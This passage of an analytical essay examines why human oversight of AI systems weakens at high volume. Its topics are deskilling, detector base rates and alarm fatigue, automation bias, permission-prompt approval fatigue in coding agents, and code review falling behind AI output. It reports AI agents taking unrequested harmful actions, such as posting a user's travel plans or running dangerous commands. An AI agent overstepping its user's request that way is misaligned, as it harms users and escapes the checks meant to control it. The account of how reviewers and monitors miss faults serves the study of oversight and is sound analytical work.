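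The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, instead of writing them, would lose her ability to spot a strategic omission. High volume probably makes this loss of skill worse. An officer with eight minutes for each claim still gets some practice at comparing documents and working out what the claimant is owed, but with 50 seconds she mostly practises reading summaries. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who start out with AI may never acquire the skills at all.

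Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of automation to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormal patterns. Experienced software developers who supervise coding agents, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

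Little of this evidence shows that people have lost a skill. A developer who trusts the tests may still be able to find the bug if asked to look for it. Lower brain connectivity doesn't show that people have become worse at judging essays, either. A better study would test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who worked without it over the same period. Mitchell and colleagues say little about how large the loss might be. The World Economic Forum article claims that in many cases reviewers could no longer do the job unaided, but it offers no measurements of lost skill. It also acknowledges that Anthropic, whose data on AI use it cites, declines to predict widespread deskilling.

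A reviewer can also fall behind because the AI improves, even if her own skills don't decline. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the same article reports that human experts answer about 65% correctly, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94%. More practice might preserve an expert's skills but still not enable her to find the model's remaining mistakes.

Where practice does help, the article suggests that professionals should regularly work without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. The benefits officer could decide a few claims each week before seeing the system's draft. If the agency recorded how well she did from the start, it would also learn whether her skills were declining.

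## Why do automatic alerts not solve the problem?

Since people cannot read everything and tend to overlook rare faults, an organisation may use software to find them. A program called a detector checks every item the AI system produces for signs of a fault, and reviewers examine only the items it flags. Intensive care units, computer security teams and chemical plants already use detectors this way to monitor patients, networks and machinery, so much of the evidence on alerts comes from settings that did not involve overseeing an AI system.

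### The base-rate calculation

Suppose an AI system produces a million items a day, of which 100 are faulty. A detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which sounds good. It correctly flags 95 faulty items. But it also flags 1% of the 999,900 sound items, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Reviewers receive 10,094 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general:

precision = (prevalence × hit rate) ÷ (prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

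If each alert takes five minutes to examine, the day's alerts take 841 hours, which would require about 140 reviewers working six hours each. Examining all million items at the same pace would take nearly 14,000 reviewers, so the detector eliminates 99% of the work, but most organisations still couldn't staff the remaining 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a hit rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. The false-alarm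 rate matters much more than the hit rate because harmless records so greatly outnumber suspicious ones.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence, which is also called the base rate. Axelsson illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

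His figures for the imaginary site were guesses, as he acknowledged, but the arithmetic applies wherever faults are rare. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still lists the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which people respond less strongly or more slowly to warnings after seeing many that needed no action.

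### Making the detector stricter

Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector misses more faults. The table shows how this might work for the same million items if the detector's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones (its d′, about 4 here) stays the same.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed | Faults that raise no alert |
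|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 140 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,081 | 7.5% | 15 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 160 | 37% | 2.2 | 40 |
| 0.001% | 38% | 48 | 79% | 0.7 | 62 |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces the number of reviewers needed by 125 but leaves 14 more faults unflagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does.

The table also assumes that reviewers judge every alert correctly, which is unlikely in the first row. Only 0.9% of the alerts there are real faults, which makes them about as rare as the skips in Mackworth's clock test. A detector that misses more faults can therefore lead to better oversight. Suppose reviewers recognise only half the real faults in the long queue from the lenient threshold, but 80% of those in the shorter queue from the strict one. They then find about 48 faults with the lenient threshold and 65 with the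 strict one, which also needs only about a tenth of the staff.

A detector with the same 95% hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would avoid the trade-off. It would raise 195 alerts a day, about half of them real, and three people could examine them.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Hospital staff work with low-precision alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients during the 31-day study. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

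Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most of the monitor's readings, caused 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The proportion of alarms that were false varied greatly by type. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. A nurse who treated all alarms as equally unreliable would be mistaken.

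Many correct alarms did not call for treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that guidelines say to treat in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Of the other 168 true alarms for this rhythm, 12 were for episodes that lasted that long, all of them life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds to sound the alarm would have eliminated 93% of these alarms but delayed the warning in every emergency, so Drew and colleagues considered such a rule too extreme. Waiting ten seconds would have eliminated 85%.

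Other false alarms could have been avoided without this trade-off. In 91% of the cases where monitors wrongly reported that a heart had stopped, at least one of the seven available readings clearly showed a heartbeat. Software that used all seven could have prevented many of these alarms and still warned of a real cardiac arrest.

### How nurses respond

In 2010, a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigation, which concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

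In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were not actionable.

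Nurses took longer to respond to potentially critical alarms when the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses responded to 90% of alarms within 25 minutes when there had been few earlier ones, and within 64 minutes when there had been 80 or more.

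Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. The nurse may already know a patient who sets off many alarms well, or the whole ward may be busy. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and only 27 alarms fell into the highest category in intensive care. They describe their results as consistent with alarm fatigue but don't claim to have proved it.

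*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) covers nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten infants in private rooms at a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. If no nurse was in the room when the alarm went off, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

However, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so it was often over before anyone could have arrived. Nurses also received every critical alarm on a handheld device and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. They were more likely to respond to longer alarms, and they responded faster to infants whose condition was unstable. The cameras could not show whether infants were worse off when no nurse came.

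### Attempts to reduce alarms

The simplest approach is to stop sounding alarms that nobody needs to act on. The San Francisco hospital turned its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm into a silent message, because guidelines recommend no treatment for it. Drew and colleagues expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

Staff can also adjust the limits for each patient. One San Francisco patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the alarm limit stayed at the default of 130. This patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, including repeated alarms for a heart rhythm problem that staff already knew about. In the same units, staff adjusted the heart-rate limits for only 51% of patients who set off heart-rate alarms. They typically raised the upper limit by five beats a minute, and the alarms did not become less frequent.

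Bigger adjustments may work better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of recent studies, describes one by Clemenson and Tellson in which changing heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without harming patients. That study was not randomised, so other changes on the unit might explain part of the drop. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) combined new default settings with nurse training in a cardiac intensive care unit, and concluded in their title that the changes were "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue".

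Longer delays before an alarm sounds could also reduce the number of alarms. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of old recordings in which extending the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have reduced alarms by 70%. The analysis did not measure whether responding to patients ten seconds later would harm them. Counting alarms has this weakness in general, because a hospital could eliminate every alarm by switching off the monitors without making patients any safer.

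Software may reduce alarms too. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 publications, found strong evidence that software can alleviate alarm fatigue, but most of the publications were about preventing technically false alarms. More accurate monitors would do little about alarms that are correct but require no action. Bonafide and colleagues found that in children's intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms were correct but only 1% were actionable.

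A detector might correctly report that a benefits decision drafted by an AI system differs from the usual wording, even though the decision itself is right. Making the detector more accurate would not give the reviewing officer fewer of these alerts to dismiss. To reduce them, the agency would have to decide which differences she needs to know about.

### Security alert queues

Companies employ security analysts to examine alerts about possible attacks on their networks. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, looked at what analysts think of these alerts. The study was qualitative, so its title is better evidence of how analysts see their work than of the actual error rate. Still, 99% would not be surprising, since about the same share of alerts are false in the base-rate calculation.

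Analysts can leave alerts in the queue, close them quickly or change the rules so that similar events no longer trigger alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* measures alert fatigue partly by the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that nobody decides on. It also counts how often analysts label a harmless event as an attack. An analyst who closed every alert as harmless without reading it would score zero on both, so a security team also has to find out how many real attacks its analysts dismissed.

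Changing the rules saves more time than closing alerts one by one. If a backup program sets off the same alert every night, an analyst can write an exclusion for it, and the alert stops. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that such exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there. An exclusion may have been sensible when the analyst wrote it, but the backup program may change or disappear while the exclusion remains. An attacker whose activity looks like a nightly backup will not raise an alert. The shorter queue looks like an improvement in precision, although part of the reduction comes from missed attacks.

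When an alert system excludes an event, the failure is harder to notice than when a nurse doesn't respond to an alarm. The ignored alarm leaves a record that someone can check after an accident, but the excluded event may leave no alert to investigate.

### Limits on alarms per operator

Refineries and chemical plants address the problem by starting with how many alarms one operator can handle. Two widely used documents, the EEMUA 191 guideline and the ISA 18.2 standard, recommend limits on the average number of alarms each operator receives in a given period. If a plant exceeds the limit, its engineers are supposed to remove or redesign alarms until the operator can respond to the rest.

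An organisation that oversees an AI system could do the same. If its ten reviewers can examine a total of 720 alerts a day, the detector described earlier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.064% to stay within that number, and it would flag about 77 of the 100 daily faults. Managers would then know that about 23 faults a day will go out without an alert, and could decide whether to accept this, hire more reviewers or buy a better detector. With the original threshold, they could be reassured that the system flags 95% of faults, even though reviewers would not properly examine most of the alerts.

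A limit on the average number of alarms per day does not protect operators when many arrive at once. If a pump fails, alarms for pressure, flow and temperature may all go off within seconds, and the operator has the least time for each when it matters most. A plant therefore also needs to count the alarms in its busiest few minutes.

Alarms are also a warning sign when staff cannot clear them by fixing the cause. Before two trains collided in Washington, DC, in 2009, the automatic train control system was generating about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits. One such circuit failed to detect a stopped train. Federal investigators concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

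### Carelessness or a reasonable response?

When somebody ignores an alert that turns out to be real, it looks like carelessness. But a nurse who goes to check one patient has to leave another, or stop preparing a drug. On a ward where 1% of alarms are actionable, she would have to answer about 100 alarms to find one that needs her. If each visit takes two minutes, that is more than three hours. It is reasonable for her to go only if:

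precision × harm she could prevent > harm from leaving her other work

If nurses decide roughly this way, they should respond faster to alarms that are more likely to be real or more dangerous, whereas nurses who are simply careless should respond to all alarms at about the same speed.

The evidence mostly favours the first explanation. A later study by Bonafide and others covered 100 children and 38 nurses. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary of the study by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and took less than a minute on average when an alarm was actionable. The hospital infers that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Actionable alarms are rare on such wards, so the average response time for them is probably based on few cases.

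Training also seems to help less than one would expect if carelessness were the main cause. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored, deactivated or were slow to answer more than half.

The reasonable explanation does not cover everything, however. The Philadelphia nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, although an alarm late in a shift is presumably no less likely to be real. Axelsson similarly thought that low precision would get a security officer into the habit of ignoring all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Someone with that habit may no longer notice an alarm that needs attention.

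Staff in San Francisco could also have prevented some of the nuisance alarms. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the setting turned on that helps the monitor recognise a pacemaker's signals, and nurses often left default limits in place. Drew and colleagues argue that monitors should suggest better settings, since nurses have many other things to remember. At the Philadelphia hospital, a nurse could not change a patient's alarm limits without a physician's order.

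People who oversee AI systems may have less information than nurses do. A nurse knows the patient and can see what kind of alarm it is before she decides whether to respond. If the benefits officer sees only that a decision has been flagged, she has to open the file to learn more. If ten reviewers received all 10,094 alerts and could not tell them apart, they would examine 720 at random and find about seven of the 95 real faults. The other 88 faulty decisions would go out even if every reviewer worked conscientiously all day.

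## Why do people approve what the machine proposes?

The estimate of seven faults assumes that a reviewer who opens a faulty decision recognises that it is wrong. She may not, even with plenty of time, because the AI system has already drafted an answer and she only has to agree with it.

### Automation bias and anchoring

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following bad advice, as when the benefits officer signs a draft refusing a valid claim. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when she misses an altered payslip that the software did not flag.

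Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. If a draft puts a self-employed tenant's income at £1,500 a month but his records point to £2,100, the officer may notice that the figure is too low and raise it only to £1,800. She could make the same mistake with a colleague's draft, since anchoring doesn't depend on trusting machines. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats anchoring as a failure to adjust far enough, and cites a model in which stopping the adjustment early is a rational way to save time.

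An officer who only lacks time would miss faults even without a draft, and would catch more of them if she had longer. Automation bias makes an officer do worse with a wrong draft than with no draft. Anchoring depends on when people see the AI system's decision. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they are more likely to agree with it if they see it before they form their own.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that compared people who prescribed drugs with and without software that warns of errors. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was right and increased them by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to warn of a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. This happened in simple tasks as well as complex ones, so it is hard to attribute to a shortage of time.

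Following the software's proposals can be reasonable. If those two percentages held generally, people would make fewer errors with the software than without it as long as it was right more than about 60% of the time. But the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

Experience makes people less likely to accept a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures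 were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each drop presumably reflects the loss of help from correct suggestions. A hospital is unlikely to buy a product that is wrong 30% of the time, but readers would have even less reason to doubt a more reliable one.

Time pressure can make these biases worse. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) argues that people in a hurry stop adjusting away from a recommendation sooner, so they end up closer to it when it is wrong. But in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to worsen the bias's effect on accuracy.

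### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat a machine's mistakes differently from a person's. The study gave 1,339 Greek teachers a very easy task. Each teacher reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise, next to a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

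When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system than if they thought a colleague had given it. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points away from the fair mark with the AI label, compared with 1.39 points with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

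However, the label explains only a small part of the error. The harsh suggested mark of 5 was three points below the fair mark, and even when it carried a colleague's name, nearly half of that error remained in teachers' final marks on average. More of the error remained when the suggested mark was too generous. Goulas and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring. That is plausible, but no group marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, and some teachers may simply have disagreed about what each answer was worth.

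It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. But the researchers asked about the grader's competence only after teachers had entered their own marks, and on average teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the supposed AI in both versions. Teachers were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI do grading, yet they corrected its harsh marks less often than a colleague's.

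### One dangerous command per session

People may do far worse when they approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission as it works. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier, a program that judges each action and blocks risky ones, would replace most of these prompts by default. The announcement includes an experiment on how well people had been doing the same job.

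Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

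Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of the table follows from the overlap that Anthropic reports:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Putting a person behind the classifier would therefore have increased the share stopped by about half a percentage point. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have rejected about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. They seem to have had particular trouble with the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those looked less dangerous.

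Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the vigilance decrement and the rarity of dangerous commands could produce a similar pattern.

Fatigue cannot be the main explanation, though, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, before they had much to be tired of. The experiment does not show why they approved them. Some may not have understood the command, some may not have read it, and some may have thought clicking "approve" was part of the job.

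Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to support a change to the product, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier does better than people. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

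Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean either that about one tester in seven catches nearly everything or that every tester catches about one command in seven. In the first case, an organisation could pick better reviewers. The early and late figures also come from different testers. If the ones who reached 50 prompts were mostly the quickest to click, fatigue accounts for less of the fall than it appears to.

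The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, none of these limitations seems large enough for 13.6% to count as effective oversight.

### When people do say no

Other people have done much better at a similar task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven and stopped nearly 60%, more than four times the share stopped in Anthropic's experiment.

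Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third needed closer review. The unrequested actions were also milder than a dangerous command, so some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post the travel plans.

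Yan's results also count against the idea that people approve too much simply because they see too many prompts. Another group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. With these rules in place, they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan treats this difference as an association because the rules determined which prompts each person saw. People firmly against an action could have banned it beforehand, leaving more willing participants to answer the prompts.

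### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Data from real use of Claude Code show a similar contrast. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Part of the gap needs no psychological explanation. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so an approval rate alone proves little about oversight. A user may also reject a safe plan because she wants the program built differently. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones.

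Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while abstract plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, and a developer can't tell what that is without opening the script.

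The same paper examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

Timing probably matters too. A plan usually comes before the agent has built anything, so rejecting it wastes little work. Requests to approve commands come while the developer is trying to do something else. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing commands defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

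In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may well be less careful than they say.

The survey also suggests that people save their attention for requests that look risky. About three quarters said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to cope with many prompts only if dangerous requests look dangerous, so it would not help with the setup script.

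People can also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost any code, so in practice they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt.

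Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded how harmful the actions were.

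### Physicians and a failing heart-sound tool

If people approve commands partly because they cannot read them, physicians who judge a medical finding for themselves should do better. A randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* tested this in November 2026. Neely (2026) summarises the trial in *A human in the loop is not a control*, an essay on AI governance. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI tool to help classify heart sounds and reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

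The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the tool had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. That is more worrying for oversight than the drop in accuracy, because someone who doesn't notice that a system is failing has no reason to report it or switch it off.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. In the final block the tool was always wrong, so each correct answer meant overruling it. The physicians therefore overruled it more than half the time, so they were not accepting its answers blindly. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched sounds and visual cues in this block, which may have made the cases harder. We can't tell how much of the drop the tool caused without knowing how well the same physicians would have classified these cases alone.

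Some physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the tool's. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, did not improve performance overall, although it should work if the problem is anchoring, since nobody can anchor on an answer they haven't seen. In the final block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the tool's answer first.

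With only 48 physicians, some of that difference may be chance, so it is not good evidence that answering first does harm, but it does suggest that the technique is not a dependable remedy. Answering first protects a reviewer only if her own answer is good and she is confident enough to keep it when the machine disagrees. A physician who is unsure about a heart sound may write down a guess and then abandon it.

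Neely notes that the trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the tool failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. He still doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. He seems right about attention, but the fault may be easier to spot for a claims assessor who has the documents in front of her.

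### Experts who ignore good advice

People also reject suggestions they should accept. When the heart-sound tool was 90% reliable, the physicians were right about 81% of the time, but they would presumably have scored 90% if they had accepted every suggestion.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found that an AI system identified every severe case of this heart valve narrowing in a selected group of patients, whereas cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6%. After they received the system's advice, their reporting stayed much the same, and the most experienced cardiologists changed least. The advice helped cardiologists agree with one another more and finish their reports faster, but it did little to correct their most important mistakes.

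The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. This may explain why studies of automation bias and studies of stubborn experts seem to contradict each other. A reviewer with a firm opinion tends to keep it, whether the machine is right or wrong, while one without an opinion tends to adopt the machine's. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, which fits this pattern.

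AI advice doesn't usually leave people worse off. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants performed better with AI than without it, and automation bias did not appear to be their main bias. A hospital that cares about average accuracy could reasonably adopt such a tool. But a reviewer who is there to catch the tool's mistakes adds little if she approves them, and she can do damage by overruling correct advice.

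High volume makes reviewers more likely to wrongly accept the system's answer than to wrongly reject it. If the benefits officer has eight minutes for each claim, she can work out what the tenant is owed, though she may then defend her own figure too stubbornly. If she has only 50 seconds, she can see the system's figure but has no time to calculate her own. Asking her for her figure before showing her the system's would not help unless the agency also restored the eight minutes.

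## What happens when the work outgrows the reviewers?

The benefits officer is invented, but real organisations have faced the same problem. At one software company, the number of code changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors reportedly spent little more than a second on each claim they denied. In the war in Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each person a computer system had marked as a militant.

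Reviews may be this short because an organisation wants proper checks but can't keep up with the work, or because it only wants the reviewers' signatures. Hiring more reviewers helps in the first case but changes little in the second.

### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, supplied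 the data but took no part in the analysis.

The developers reached the target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

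The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The percentages fell while the total number of pull requests grew, so they can give the wrong idea of what reviewers did. The table converts them into rough numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

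| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers together commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew by almost as much. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and almost nine tenths of the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review.

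A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues had no record of how long people spent reading, so the comments are only a rough guide to how closely they read. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more pull requests to read and typically more code in each.

Waiting times rose, as expected when work approaches review capacity. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours, then fell because the company was sending more changes around its human reviewers, not because it had learned to review faster. Late in the study, it also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

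### Reverts and follow-up fixes did not rise

Thinner human review did no visible damage to the code. When a change causes problems, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and their share of a developer's work did not rise after the developer started using AI.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes more often. In the week after such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which has nothing to do with faults in the earlier change. These developers were apparently just busier, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

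This result deserves as much weight as the fall in review. If effective oversight means less harm, a company loses nothing by dropping reviews that weren't catching problems. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. The study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart, but either would be good news for the company.

However, counting reverts and fixes misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The search also counted only fixes that the original author made within two weeks, so it would miss later fixes and those made by colleagues. And the company decided which changes to label as AI-written, so the labelled changes may be safer than other AI-written ones.

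The number of faults can also grow while the share of changes with faults stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer by about 40% and bug fixes by about 160%, while pull requests overall rose by about 80%. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and that limited claim seems right.

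### Do people review AI-written code less carefully?

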